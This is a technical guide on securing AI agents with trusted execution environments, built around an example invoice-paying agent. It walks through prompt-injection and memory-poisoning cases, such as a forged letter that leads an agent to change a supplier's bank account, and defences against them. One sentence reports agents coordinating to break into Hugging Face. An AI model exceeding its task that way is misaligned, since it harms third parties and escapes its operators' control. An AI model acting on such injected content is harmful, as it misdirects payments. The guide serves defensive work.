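Suppose two subsidiaries of the company share the invoice agent and its document store. An employee of one subsidiary asks what a supplier usually charges, and the store returns the prices that the other subsidiary negotiated. The disk is encrypted and the operator has seen nothing, but the store decrypts documents for anyone the agent serves, so the wrong subsidiary has read the data.

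The store therefore has to check permissions for each search. It should leave out documents that the user may not see before it looks for the closest matches, and it should take the user's identity from the login. If the model supplies the identity, a hidden instruction can change it. Shared stores also spread poison, since a false note saved for one user can turn up in another user's prompt. (Memory that several agents write to has the same weakness.)

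Forough and colleagues cite a design called Collaborative Memory, which records who may see what and keeps those permissions up to date. They suggest combining it with a TEE-based store that releases documents only after attestation, and note that nobody has done so yet.

Their survey also claims that long-term vector stores are "currently unprotected in all deployed CC [confidential computing] frameworks". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a company can install an ordinary document store in a confidential virtual machine and keep its contents from the operator. AgentStore also protects long-term memory, but it is part of a prototype and holds an ordered log rather than a searchable index.

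The claim is more convincing in a narrower form, that no deployed framework both checks attestation for each search and proves that the results are complete and up to date. Omega doesn't contradict this. But the claim dates from May 2026, and products may have changed since. A buyer should ask the vendor where the search index is decrypted, whether the store can detect a rollback, and how it separates users.

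### Rules for what the agent keeps

Most agents save too much. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* found that saving and retrieving memories often helps an agent with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The invoice agent needs very little memory, and ordinary code can write all of it. After each payment, the harness can record the supplier's number, the invoice number, the amount, the date and the bank's confirmation. The model shouldn't be able to add its own notes unless the company wants it to, in which case they should go into a separate store that doesn't affect payments.

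Every memory entry needs a label showing which email, tool or person supplied the content, and when. The harness has to write this label, because the model can be tricked into writing a false one, such as "confirmed by accounting". In *MemPoison*'s tests, content from tools or other agents corrupted more answers than content from the user, so those entries should get the strictest checks. A summary should carry the label of its least trusted source. Otherwise, a line from a stranger's email looks like the company's own knowledge once the agent has summarised it.

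Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do harm. An unconfirmed note might expire after, say, 30 days, and the harness can check anything older against its original source. But payment records should last at least as long as the company's accounts, because if they expire while a supplier can still resend an old invoice, the agent loses its evidence that the company has paid.

The company has to delete every copy of the data, including those in checkpoints, backups, summaries and the search index. If a log is append-only, the company can encrypt each supplier's entries with a separate key and destroy that key to make them unreadable. The key store then needs rollback protection too, because restoring an old copy would bring back the key. Nobody can reliably remove a single fact from fine-tuned weights, so the company should keep personal and changeable data out of the training examples.

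If somebody discovers a poisoned entry, it is safer to use the source labels to delete everything that came from the same sender, and then to check each payment that relied on those entries. Restoring the whole memory to a date before the attack would also erase the invoice agent's record of every payment made since then.

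## Follow a task from one agent to another

The second agent sends reports to the invoice agent, but it also has its own tools and credentials, which it may use when the invoice agent asks it to check a supplier. The analyst therefore has to follow the task beyond the invoice agent until it reaches a tool that changes something.

### How A2A passes on a task

Google developed the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) and later contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent that accepts tasks publishes an Agent Card, which lists its skills and its address. Another agent reads the card and sends a task as a message. The task then moves through states such as "submitted" and "completed", and the first agent returns the result as text or files.

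A2A defines these messages but leaves most questions of authority open. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says A2A's security guidance focuses on encrypted web connections and OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The specification has no standard way to record who delegated what to whom. Version 1.0 added signed Agent Cards, but a signature shows only who published the card, not whether the agent should do everything the card lists.

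Version 1.0 also lets an agent pause in the middle of a task and ask for authorization. The request travels back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the specification deliberately doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Suppose the second agent asks, "May I correct this supplier's record?" and a clerk says yes. A2A doesn't settle whether the clerk has allowed one new address or any change to the record, so the company has to. (AGNTCY develops identity software meant to fill this gap.)

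### Four questions at every hop

A hop is a step where one party hands the task to the next. At each hop, an analyst should ask who is acting, with whose authority, within which limits, and what proves it. The answers should describe what the receiving system can check, which is often less than what the parties intended.

Suppose the company has given the second agent a credential for the supplier database so that it can correct outdated addresses. The accounts manager has told the invoice agent to pay genuine invoices from approved suppliers. The chain then looks like this:

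| Hop | Who is acting? | With whose authority? | Within which limits? | What proves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to invoice agent | The manager | The company's | "Pay genuine invoices from approved suppliers" | The manager's login |
| Invoice agent to second agent | The invoice agent | The company's | "Check this supplier" | The invoice agent's token and signature |
| Second agent to supplier database | The second agent | Its own | Whatever its credential permits, including new bank details | The second agent's credential |

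The limits on the first two hops exist only as text, so the database can't apply them. It receives no record that the task began as a check, and it accepts any request that the second agent's credential permits.

### How "check this supplier" becomes "update its bank account"

An invoice for 4,200 euros arrives from a supplier that the company hasn't used for a year. The task could then go wrong as follows:

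1. The invoice agent sends the second agent a signed request: "Check this supplier and make sure our record is current." The manager never mentioned the record. The model added that part because it seemed helpful.
2. The second agent verifies the signature and collects documents about the supplier. One is a forged letter that a fraudster has put on a lookalike website. It says that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number.
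3. The second agent's model concludes that the record is out of date and requests an update. Its harness signs the request.
4. The database verifies the signature and the credential, and stores the new account number.
5. The second agent sends a signed reply: "Supplier is sound, record updated."
6. The invoice agent takes the account number from the database and pays the fraudster.

Every signature is valid, every sender is genuine, and nobody has altered a message in transit. The harness and the credential broker also accept the false number because it is now in the supplier database.

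The invoice agent's credential lets it look up suppliers but not change them. Its request still led to a change because the second agent acted with its own, wider authority. This makes the second agent a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

The easiest remedy is to remove the second agent's permission to change bank details. A person can make those changes after phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. Bank details change rarely, so this probably takes little time, and it doesn't require a new protocol.

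Agents can also go beyond their task when no fraudster is involved, as OpenAI's did when they coordinated to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Checking their identities would have confirmed only that they were OpenAI's agents. AGNTCY argues that an agent with a legitimate objective can find an illegitimate way to reach it, and that this way remains available if authority belongs to the agent rather than to the task.

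### Authority that can only shrink

A scoped token can carry the limits of a task in a form that the database can check. If each agent may only narrow the token before passing it on, the permissions along the chain satisfy

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂

where P₀ is the set of actions that the manager allows, P₁ the set that the invoice agent passes on, and P₂ the set that reaches the database. For the supplier check, they might be:

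- P₀: read any supplier's record and pay approved invoices.
- P₁: read this supplier's record until 5 p.m. today.
- P₂: read this supplier's name and address until 5 p.m. today.

Changing a bank account is not in P₀, so no later agent can add it, even if a forged letter has misled its model. For delegated tasks, the database must also stop accepting the second agent's general credential. Otherwise, the agent can use it instead of the narrow token.

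In *InterSAGE*, Zou and colleagues start this chain before anyone assigns a task. The developer signs a limit on what an agent may ever do. The company that operates the agent can narrow that limit, and each session gets at most what is left. Because the limits are part of signed credentials, a careless change to a policy file can't widen them later. This is still only a design, since Zou and colleagues leave performance tests and detailed security proofs to later publications. *AIP* (2026) proposes verifiable delegation across A2A and MCP.

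Narrowing tokens and attestation solve different problems:

| Question | Narrowing token | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the manager allow this action? | Answers it, if the permissions are precise enough | Doesn't answer it |
| Which code is making the request? | Doesn't answer it | Answers it for the moment of measurement |
| Can a thief use a copied token? | Yes, unless the token also requires a key | Makes theft harder if that key never leaves the TEE |
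| Has a false document misled the agent? | Doesn't answer it, but limits the damage | Doesn't answer it |

In the supplier example, a narrow token would have stopped the update without any special hardware. A TEE would not have stopped it, but becomes important if the company doesn't trust the operator of the second agent's machine. The company can use both by issuing the token only to an attested agent and tying the token to a key that the TEE generated.

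Neither of them stops the second agent from wrongly reporting that a fraudulent supplier is sound. That report needs no permission beyond reading.

### Why attesting each hop does not attest the chain

Suppose both agents and the database run in TEEs. The company attests the invoice agent, the invoice agent attests the second agent, and the second agent attests the database. All three checks succeed, but the company can't conclude that the whole chain is trustworthy.

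The company never saw the evidence about the database, so it has to rely on the second agent's list of acceptable software, which may include an old version with a known flaw. The checks also happened at different times, and the database may have restarted with other software since the second agent checked it. None of the evidence is connected to the task, so it shows that the database runs approved code but not that the manager's instructions covered the update.

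Forough and colleagues describe current attestation as bilateral, with one verifier checking one TEE, and say that no TEE architecture natively extends this to a chain. They argue that whether the company can trust the database on the second agent's word depends on what the attested claims mean, how delegation works and whether the second agent has the authority to vouch for others.

Sometimes trust does carry over. If the second agent's measured code always checks the database against a fixed list and refuses to connect when the check fails, the company also learns something about the database by attesting that code. But somebody at the company has to read the code and the list to know this. If another firm runs the second agent, that firm may be unwilling to share them.

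### What a proof of the whole chain would need

Imagine that the database demanded proof of the whole chain before changing an account number. Each party would add a signed entry that includes a hash of the previous one, so that nobody could swap or remove an entry in the middle unnoticed. From these entries, the database would have to establish the following:

- Code identity: each agent's entry includes an attestation of its code and of the key that signed the entry. The measurements are on the database's own list of known-good values.
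- Freshness: the attestations are recent and belong to this request. The database can send a random challenge that every agent in the chain has to include in its new attestation.
- Scope of delegation: each entry states what the next party may do, and no entry permits more than the one before.
- Revocation: nobody has withdrawn any of the permissions by the time the database makes the change. If the manager cancels the task, all permissions derived from it become invalid.

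Forough and colleagues add provenance, a record of where each result came from. In the example, this record would show that the new account number came from an unfamiliar website, which might make a clerk suspicious. Their survey found no complete scheme that combines all these properties and can verify a chain efficiently.

Some of the necessary mechanisms exist. For example, *Sharing is caring* (2026) describes how a confidential virtual machine on Arm's architecture can add measurements of events to its attestation while it runs. A harness could use this to record a hash of each task it accepts, which would connect the task to the evidence about the code.

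With such a proof, the database would refuse the update because the manager had allowed only reading. But if the manager had told the agents to keep supplier records current, the proof would be complete and the database would store the fraudster's account number.

### Models are poor judges of attestation

An agent also needs a way to decide whether another agent's attestation is good enough. The easiest way is to put the attestation result into the prompt and let the model decide what to share. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how models respond to such evidence.

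Their test is based on a proposal called an NDAI zone, in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate over an invention inside a TEE. If they reach no deal, the TEE deletes everything they told each other. The inventor's agent can therefore describe the invention without the risk that the investor will refuse a deal and keep the idea.

Bottazzi and Park had ten models play the inventor's agent, using ten inventions and four kinds of evidence about security. They ran each combination five times, which makes 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals everything). The table shows the average scores for all ten models and for two that reacted very differently:

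| Evidence given to the model | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that there is no TEE | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.294 |
| A statement that there is a TEE | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.569 |
| The same statement and a successful attestation | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.163 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

The unproven statement alone raised disclosure by 47% on average. A successful attestation added little to the average because seven of the ten models revealed more and three revealed less. A failed attestation made all ten reveal less than they did with the statement alone.

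Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The first claim is too strong. No model ran in a TEE, and the attestation was a simulated tool result that reported success or failure, so the models may have reacted to a negative message without assessing any evidence. The study also uses disclosure to measure how safe a model considers its surroundings, but a model might withhold details for other reasons, such as to improve its bargaining position.

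The result is still a good reason not to let the model make this decision. If an unproven statement makes models reveal more, a fraudster can add "this conversation takes place in a secure enclave" to an email. A false report of a failed attestation might stop an agent from sharing what it should. The invoice agent's harness should therefore verify the second agent's attestation in ordinary code, and refuse the connection if the check fails.

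### BlockA2A and records on a ledger

When a payment has gone to the wrong account, the company needs to find out which agent did what. The two agents may belong to different firms, and each could edit its own log. BlockA2A puts identities and task records on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries no participant can change alone. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlockA2A*, describe a process that would work like this for the supplier check:

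1. Each agent creates a pair of keys and a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that it can prove is its own by signing with its private key. It also writes a document listing its public key, address and permissions, and stores a hash of the document on the ledger.
2. The invoice agent signs its request and sends it with its identifier.
3. The second agent looks up the identifier on the ledger and gets the hash, along with a note of whether somebody has revoked the identity.
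4. It fetches the document from storage outside the ledger and compares it with the hash. It then verifies the signature and checks that the listed permissions cover the request.
5. The ledger records each change in the task's state, with hashes of the important data.

After the fraud, nobody could quietly delete the entry showing that the second agent had requested the update. But BlockA2A might well have allowed the update, because the permissions in step 4 belong to the agent rather than to the task. The paper's sample document lists only "read" and "write". Contracts, which are programs on BlockA2A's ledger, can enforce narrower rules, but somebody would have to write a rule that distinguishes checking a supplier from changing its account.

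The ledger also can't show whether a document was true when an agent registered it. The agent writes its own list of permissions, and at registration the contract checks only that the identifier has the right format and is unique. The document doesn't include a measurement of the agent's code, so it can't replace attestation.

There is little evidence that BlockA2A stops attacks. Zou and colleagues match each type of attack with a defence and argue that the defence would work, but they report no attacks that they ran, even though the abstract says that empirical evaluations demonstrate BlockA2A's effectiveness. Against prompt injection, for instance, BlockA2A compares the hash of the received text with a hash on the ledger. This would reveal an altered message, but it would miss the forged letter, which reached the second agent exactly as the fraudster wrote it.

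In the paper's tests, verifying a signature took 13 milliseconds, recording a change in a task's state took 64, and revoking an agent's permissions took about 92. These are averages over ten runs on a local test network, without network delay. A ledger shared by several companies would be slower, though perhaps still fast enough for an agent whose model takes seconds to respond.

Several of the same researchers have since moved away from the blockchain. In *InterSAGE*, Zou and colleagues say that delays, transaction fees and the need for all participants to share a ledger limited where BlockA2A could be used. In the new design, each agent signs its own log with a key that the operating system's kernel protects, and the hash of each entry depends on the entry before it. This is easier to deploy, but whoever controls the machine could probably still delete the latest entries. Another party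 would have to keep a copy of the newest hash to detect this.

### CAEC and memory shared between agents

Agents that work closely together may need to exchange large amounts of data. If two agents run in separate confidential virtual machines on the same computer, they normally share no protected memory. Whatever they exchange passes through memory that the hypervisor can read, so the sender has to encrypt it and the receiver has to decrypt it.

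Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, remove this step for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, whose confidential virtual machines are called realms. They changed the firmware that separates realms so that two of them can share a region of protected memory:

1. The firmware gives each new realm a unique identifier and includes it in the realm's attestation.
2. The owner of each realm attests the other realm and passes the verified identifier to its own.
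3. One realm creates the shared region, names the other realm and decides whether it may write or only read.
4. The other realm names the first one in return. The firmware connects them only if both have agreed.
5. The realm that created the region can withdraw access at any time.

An operator could let a genuine realm pass attestation, shut it down and start a malicious one at the same memory address. If other realms identified it only by address, they would treat the replacement as the original. CAEC's identifier prevents this because the replacement gets a new one, so other realms don't connect to it. This attack matters for any attestation between agents.

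Exchanging messages this way took 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting them with OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and the advantage grew with message size. CAEC was as fast as exchanging unencrypted messages through ordinary memory, so the whole gain came from skipping encryption. Sharing one copy of a language model between two or three realms cut total memory use by 16.6 to 44.4%.

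These figures are estimates of how CAEC would perform on real hardware. No commercial processor supported Arm's confidential computing architecture when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests, so they measured speed on a small board that imitates realms in software without isolating them. They used Arm's simulator to check that the design works. The study didn't cover physical attacks or side channels. The design would need new hardware to work on AMD SEV-SNP, because AMD's processors allow only one virtual machine to access each protected page of memory. For Intel TDX, a change to Intel's trusted software might be enough.

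The invoice agent would gain little from CAEC, because its requests to the second agent are a few sentences long and encrypting them takes almost no time compared with running the model. Both agents would also have to run on the same machine. CAEC is more promising for agents that share a large model or many documents. Such agents should copy a message out of the shared region before checking it, because a partner with write access could change the message after it is checked but before it is used.

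### Standards for agent identity

The 2026 proposals for agent identity differ mainly in who vouches for an agent. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) relies on certificate authorities, as secure websites do. When one agent starts another, cryptographic evidence links the new agent to its parent. Agents from different organisations need explicit authorisation to interact. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Trujillo submitted it as an individual, and it has not been adopted as a standard. It expires in March 2027.

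Decentralised identifiers, which BlockA2A uses, are further along. According to *AIP*, version 1.1 of the standard became a World Wide Web Consortium Candidate Recommendation in March 2026. But *AIP* argues that these identifiers don't remove the need for a trusted authority. An agent can prove that it owns an identifier, but the company still needs some outside reason to trust the agent. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) seems to accept this. Its ledger distributes identities and lists of revoked credentials, but trusted issuers sign the credentials, and the ledger is not the root of trust.

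*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) combines both approaches. In its design, registrars check evidence about an agent before it joins. Before interacting with that agent, others can verify its identity and check that the information about it is still current. Existing agents could adopt the scheme and keep using MCP and A2A.

The company in the example uses only two agents and one supplier database, so issuing its own certificates is probably enough. A decentralised system makes more sense when many organisations share no common authority. In either case, the company should check how quickly a revocation takes effect. Trujillo's draft uses certificate revocation lists, which verifiers typically download periodically. If the supplier database fetched a new list once a day, a revoked agent could keep changing records for up to 24 hours. The database should therefore check the agent's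 current status before every change to a bank account.

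## Place the hardware boundary and check what it attests

So far, the invoice agent's harness, credentials and memory have run in one confidential virtual machine, with the model on a confidential GPU. The company could put much less inside the hardware boundary, which is the limit of what a TEE isolates and attests. The right choice depends on which attackers the company worries about most.

### Three places for the boundary

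| Inside the TEE | What the operator can still do | What a hijacked agent can still do | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Read the bank token and the payment record, and change payment requests | Use the token, and perhaps reveal it | A model owner who wants to keep the weights secret |
| Only the credential broker and the policy check | Read invoices and prompts, and send the broker false requests | Anything the policy permits | A company that fears theft of money more than theft of data |
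| The whole agent | Watch the pattern of connections, or switch the machine off | Use the token, and perhaps reveal it | A company that must hide its data from the operator |

If the harness runs on an unprotected rented machine, a TEE around the model gives the company little protection. The harness writes every prompt and receives every answer, so the machine's operator can read them or change the account number after a payment request leaves the TEE. Protecting only the model makes more sense if the company runs the harness on its own premises and rents just the model.

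*Airlock* (2026) describes the second option. Its design keeps the policy check and the credentials in a confidential virtual machine whose memory the agent can't read. The user sets the policy and supplies the credentials before the agent starts. If an attacker later takes over the agent, its file and network requests still have to satisfy the policy. According to *TEEs in Practice*, a set of informal notes, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase similarly enforces its signing rules in the same enclave as the key. If the check ran elsewhere, whoever controlled that machine could skip it and request a signature.

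A security chip can also protect a key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) distinguishes three levels of protection. At the lowest level, the key has no hardware isolation. At the middle level, dedicated hardware holds the key, but nothing isolates the software around it. At the highest level, a TEE protects both the key and the agent's code. The middle level makes the key hard to copy, but an operator who controls the software could probably still get the chip to sign a false request.

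Only the third option hides the invoices and the payment record from the operator. The broker should still run in a second TEE or on the company's own server, where a hijacked agent can't reach it.

Forough and colleagues conclude from their survey that the boundary should enclose whatever is most valuable, which need not be the whole system. In the invoice agent, the most valuable parts are the bank token and the payment rules. A company with its own server can keep both there without special hardware, then decide whether its invoices are secret enough to justify a TEE for the rest of the system.

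### Releasing a credential after attestation

A TEE should start without any credentials, because the operator can usually copy the image it starts from. The company releases them afterwards from a server that the Confidential Computing Consortium calls a key broker service. If the credential broker runs in its own TEE, it gets the bank token like this:

1. The broker generates a key pair in its TEE and answers the server's challenge with the usual signed evidence, which also includes a hash of the public key.
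2. The server verifies the evidence. It also checks facts that the hardware can't attest, such as whether this version is still on the approved list, whether another copy is already running and whether the memory counter has its latest value.
3. The server encrypts the token with the broker's public key, so only the attested program can decrypt it.
4. The server records which version received the token and when the token expires.

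*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) describes a similar procedure within a single program, where the secret goes to a small trusted component and never directly to the application. Likewise, the company should encrypt the bank token for the broker, not for the harness.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how attestation can also authenticate a live connection by including the connection's key in the signed evidence. This is meant to prevent relay attacks, in which an operator passes off a genuine TEE's evidence as its own. However, the Consortium reports known relay, replay and diversion attacks on protocols that combine attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections. A buyer should therefore ask which protocol a product uses and who has analysed it.

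As *πCreds* (2026) notes, a physical attack that extracts the hardware's attestation key defeats the whole procedure.

### When code or tools change at run time

The measurements describe the code that the TEE loaded. An agent can change in several ways afterwards, and the company needs a rule for each of them:

| Change | Does the original attestation reveal it? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
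| A new version of the harness | No, but a new attestation after the restart does | Approve the new measurement, remove the old one and release the credentials again |
| A new payment policy | No | Measure the new policy before it takes effect, and have a person approve it |
| A new tool or tool description | No | Block the tool until a person approves the new definition |
| Different software on a tool's server | No | Attest the server again before any high-risk call |
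| Code that the model writes | No | Run it without credentials, isolated from the harness |

An ordinary login doesn't verify which software the tool's server is running. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a valid token for updating a support ticket. Before the request arrives, the provider rolls the server back to a version with a known flaw. The token is still valid, so the flawed version handles the request.

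Their design requires a fresh check for each high-risk call. Suppose a program needs to change a supplier's bank details after a clerk has approved the change:

1. A verifier checks new evidence about the database server.
2. Another service issues a lease, a short-lived permission for this one change. The lease names the server, the operation, the supplier and the permitted values, and only the program that requested it can use it.
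3. A gate in front of the database compares the request and the server's state with the lease. It refuses the request if anything doesn't match.

Low-risk requests, such as looking up an address, can continue to use ordinary tokens.

In Ding and colleagues' tests, the full design blocked every type of attack they tried and allowed all the legitimate tasks. Attesting the server only at the start of a connection did not block all of the attacks. The 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5% of calls exceed, was about a quarter higher than with an ordinary login. The main experiments simulated the attestation, so they tested the logic of the checks, not the hardware. The design also assumes that the gate is trustworthy, although the tool's provider controls it. A company that distrusts the provider would need to attest the gate too.

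Updating an agent is harder if it has to keep its state. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes one approach, in which the old version's memory is encrypted and transferred to the new TEE while a separate "Migration Enclave" manages the keys. The company can avoid this with the invoice agent by stopping it between two payments, starting the new version with an empty prompt, and releasing the key to the payment record once the new version has passed attestation.

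### Omega: three privilege levels in one machine

Omega, which Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, combines many of these elements. It runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine and divides that machine with a feature of AMD's processors called virtual machine privilege levels. Code at a lower level can't access the memory of a higher one:

- The highest level, level 0, contains a small trusted monitor. It measures the other components as they load and controls which memory they can access.
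- Level 1 contains the platform and the orchestrator. They manage storage and the connection to the confidential GPU, start the agents and check their requests.
- Level 2 contains the agents and the service that runs the model. Each agent has its own memory and no direct access to the network or the disk.

If the company used Omega, the invoice agent would run at level 2, and its payment requests would have to pass through level 1. A credential broker at level 1 would be out of a hijacked agent's reach, even though both were in the same virtual machine.

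Measuring every component for every request would take too long, so Omega measures only what has changed. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation:

1. When the machine starts, it measures each part of the platform and continues only if the value matches a known one. The platform also verifies the GPU.
2. The first time a user connects, they send a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key. The user verifies it and sets up an encrypted connection.
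3. The first time the user runs an agent, Omega measures its code, its model, its data and its policy, and keeps the results in protected memory.
4. After each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements in a report, which it returns along with the result.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega machine. The proof holds even if an attacker controls the whole network, but it assumes the processor's and GPU's own reports are reliable.

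Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component behaves as measured once it passes validation, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise.

### A policy for the invoice agent

Omega checks an agent's requests to tools and other agents outside the agent itself, at level 1. The agent can't change or skip these checks. Bodea and colleagues designed a small language for the rules, which Omega translates for an existing policy engine. In that language, a payment policy could look like this:

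```
allow_payment :-
    endpointIs("company_bank")
  ∧ functionIs("pay")
  ∧ isInList(argVal("account"), approved_accounts)
  ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 5000)
  ∧ strRegexMatch(argVal("reference"), "^INV-[0-9]{6}$")
  ∧ le(numCalls("pay"), 1)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all six conditions must hold. The agent may call only the payment function of the company's own bank. The account has to be on a list that the company supplies, and the amount can be at most 5,000 euros. The reference must be "INV-" followed by six digits, and the agent can pay only once. (The company also has to know over what period Omega counts the payments, and whether the count survives a restart.)

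Suppose an approved supplier is owed 420 euros. Its invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay 4,200, and the model follows it. The request goes to the right bank, the supplier's account is on the list, the amount is below 5,000 euros, the reference has the right form and this is the first payment. Omega allows the request, and the supplier receives 3,780 euros too much. Attestation also succeeds, because the approved code applied the approved policy.

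The company can prevent this overpayment with a stricter rule. Omega's policies can contain blanks that the user fills in for each request. Ordinary code could fill in the exact account and amount from the purchase order, and the policy would then require `eq(argVal("amount"), approved_amount)` instead of an upper limit. But if the supplier never delivered the goods, or the account number on file is false, the payment would still satisfy every condition in the policy.

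Tracking where each value came from has a similar limit. *Kairos* (2026) compares the values in an agent's requests with values from trusted sources, but it can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one. If the company owed somebody else exactly 4,200 euros, the false amount would look trusted. The rule therefore has to tie the amount to the supplier and the order.

### How well the policies worked

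Bodea and colleagues tested Omega's policies against five types of attack, using simulated tools and the model GPT OSS 120B. Each type succeeded 90 to 100% of the time without the policies and never with them.

The team wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so the zeros show that the policy engine works, but not that a company would think of the right rules. The attack closest to the invoice agent's situation increased the amount of a bank transfer. The policy for that attack required a person's approval, so the zero depends on that person noticing the wrong amount.

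Blocking an attack also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task. The model normally made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts. Malicious text in the prompt lowered that rate to 71.2%, and the policy raised it only to 81%. With a small DeepSeek model, the policy raised the rate under attack from 18.3% to 27.3%. A fraudster who can't steal money might therefore still delay the company's payments.

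Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, which is little compared with 1.67 seconds for a request to the model.

### What Omega costs

Attestation is slow the first time:

| What Omega attests | Time | When it has to repeat this |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | After a restart or a change to the platform |
| Model | 15.6 s | When the model changes |
| Agent | 1.6 s | When the agent's code changes |
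| Input and output | About 0.2 s | For every request |
| Total at first use | About 25.7 s | |

With cached reports, a repeated request to the same agent should need only the last 0.2 seconds. An agent with new code on the same platform and model would need about 1.8 seconds.

Bodea and colleagues also compared Omega's performance with three ordinary ways to run agents:

| Compared with one of these per agent | Time per step | Start-up | Memory |
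|---|---|---|---|
| Container, GPU not confidential | 36% longer on average | 3.3 times slower | 1.54 GiB more |
| Virtual machine, GPU not confidential | 7% longer on average | 65 times faster | 5.7 times less |
| Confidential virtual machine and GPU | 5 to 20% shorter | 181 times faster | 10.6 times less |

The large gains in start-up time and memory come from sharing one virtual machine among many agents. A confidential virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and a server with AMD SEV-SNP can run only around 500 of them. A company with two agents would gain little from sharing. According to the paper's introduction, Omega matches the performance of non-confidential systems, which is hard to reconcile with steps that take 36% longer than in containers. The step times also exclude the time Omega takes to calculate measurements.

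Omega is a promising design, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole. The tested prototype lacked trusted boot and isolation between privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to task time, so the missing isolation probably doesn't distort the speed figures much. Its absence matters more for security, because the tests couldn't show whether a hijacked agent could reach level 1. Omega also leaves physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks out of scope.

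### AgenTEE: separate machines on a phone

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent differently. It is designed for phones and other edge devices, where different firms may supply the agent, the model and the apps the agent uses. These firms don't trust one another or the device's operating system.

Each component therefore runs in its own realm, Arm's term for a confidential virtual machine. A realm starts from a public image that contains no secrets. The owner verifies the realm's attestation and then sends it the private parts, such as prompts, code or model weights. The realms exchange data through CAEC's protected shared memory.

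If code is sent after attestation, the other firms cannot use the launch measurement to check it, because that measurement covers only the public image. They would need the realm to measure the later code too.

AgenTEE was at most 5.14% slower from request to answer than ordinary processes on the same device. For example, a chatbot with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 289.55 seconds to answer instead of 277.80. Both times are long because the team, as with CAEC, had to test on a small board instead of real hardware. The figures are medians of nine queries, so they give only a rough idea of the slowdown.

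AgenTEE's design has no equivalent of Omega's policy check, so it keeps the components apart without limiting what the agent may do. It also leaves physical and side-channel attacks out of scope. This matters more on a phone than in a data centre, because the firms need protection from a possibly dishonest user who holds the device.

The company could copy the phone layout for its invoice agent by running the harness, the model and the broker in separate virtual machines. A flaw in the harness would then not expose the broker's memory, even without privilege levels.

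### Nine goals and seven systems

To compare such systems, Forough and colleagues use nine security goals. For the invoice agent, they would mean the following:

| Goal | Meaning for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | The operator can't read invoices or prompts |
| Model confidentiality | Nobody can copy the weights or the standing instructions |
| Execution integrity | The approved code runs, in the intended state |
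| Memory confidentiality | The operator can't read the payment record or the KV cache |
| Tool-call integrity | The operator can't change a payment request, and requests go out only if the policy allows them |
| Message authenticity | A report from the second agent really comes from that agent |
| Provenance | The company can trace an account number to its source and to the attested components that handled it |
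| Freshness | Nobody can pass off an old attestation, permission or result as current |
| Side-channel resistance | Timing and memory accesses don't reveal the data |

None of the goals requires that the right supplier get the right amount. Forough and colleagues say they deliberately chose goals narrower than the safety of the whole agent.

Their survey rates seven systems against these goals. Three of the systems protect only model calls: TEESlice encloses the sensitive layers of a model, CMIF processes the first layer in a TEE on the user's side and replaces sensitive words with similar ones, and TEEChat runs a chat service in a confidential virtual machine. The other four are Omega, AttestMCP, CAEC and BlockA2A. The table gives the survey's ratings, with five corrections:

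| Goal | TEESlice | CMIF | TEEChat | Omega | AttestMCP | CAEC | BlockA2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model confidentiality | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Execution integrity | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Memory confidentiality | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes (survey: partly) | No | Yes | No |
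| Tool-call integrity | No | No | No | Yes | Partly (survey: yes) | No | No |
| Message authenticity | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Provenance | No | No | No | Partly | Partly (survey: yes) | Partly | Partly (survey: yes) |
| Freshness | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Side-channel resistance | No | Partly | Partly | No (survey: partly) | No | No | No |

The reasons for the corrections are:

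- Omega excludes side-channel attacks, so it gets no credit for resisting them. On the other hand, its design encrypts both the agent's working memory and its stored log, which meets the survey's definition of memory confidentiality.
- AttestMCP contains no TEE, so an operator could read its message key and change a tool call, and nothing links a result to attested code.
- BlockA2A records who did what, but not which code did it. Another table in the same survey describes its support for provenance as partial.

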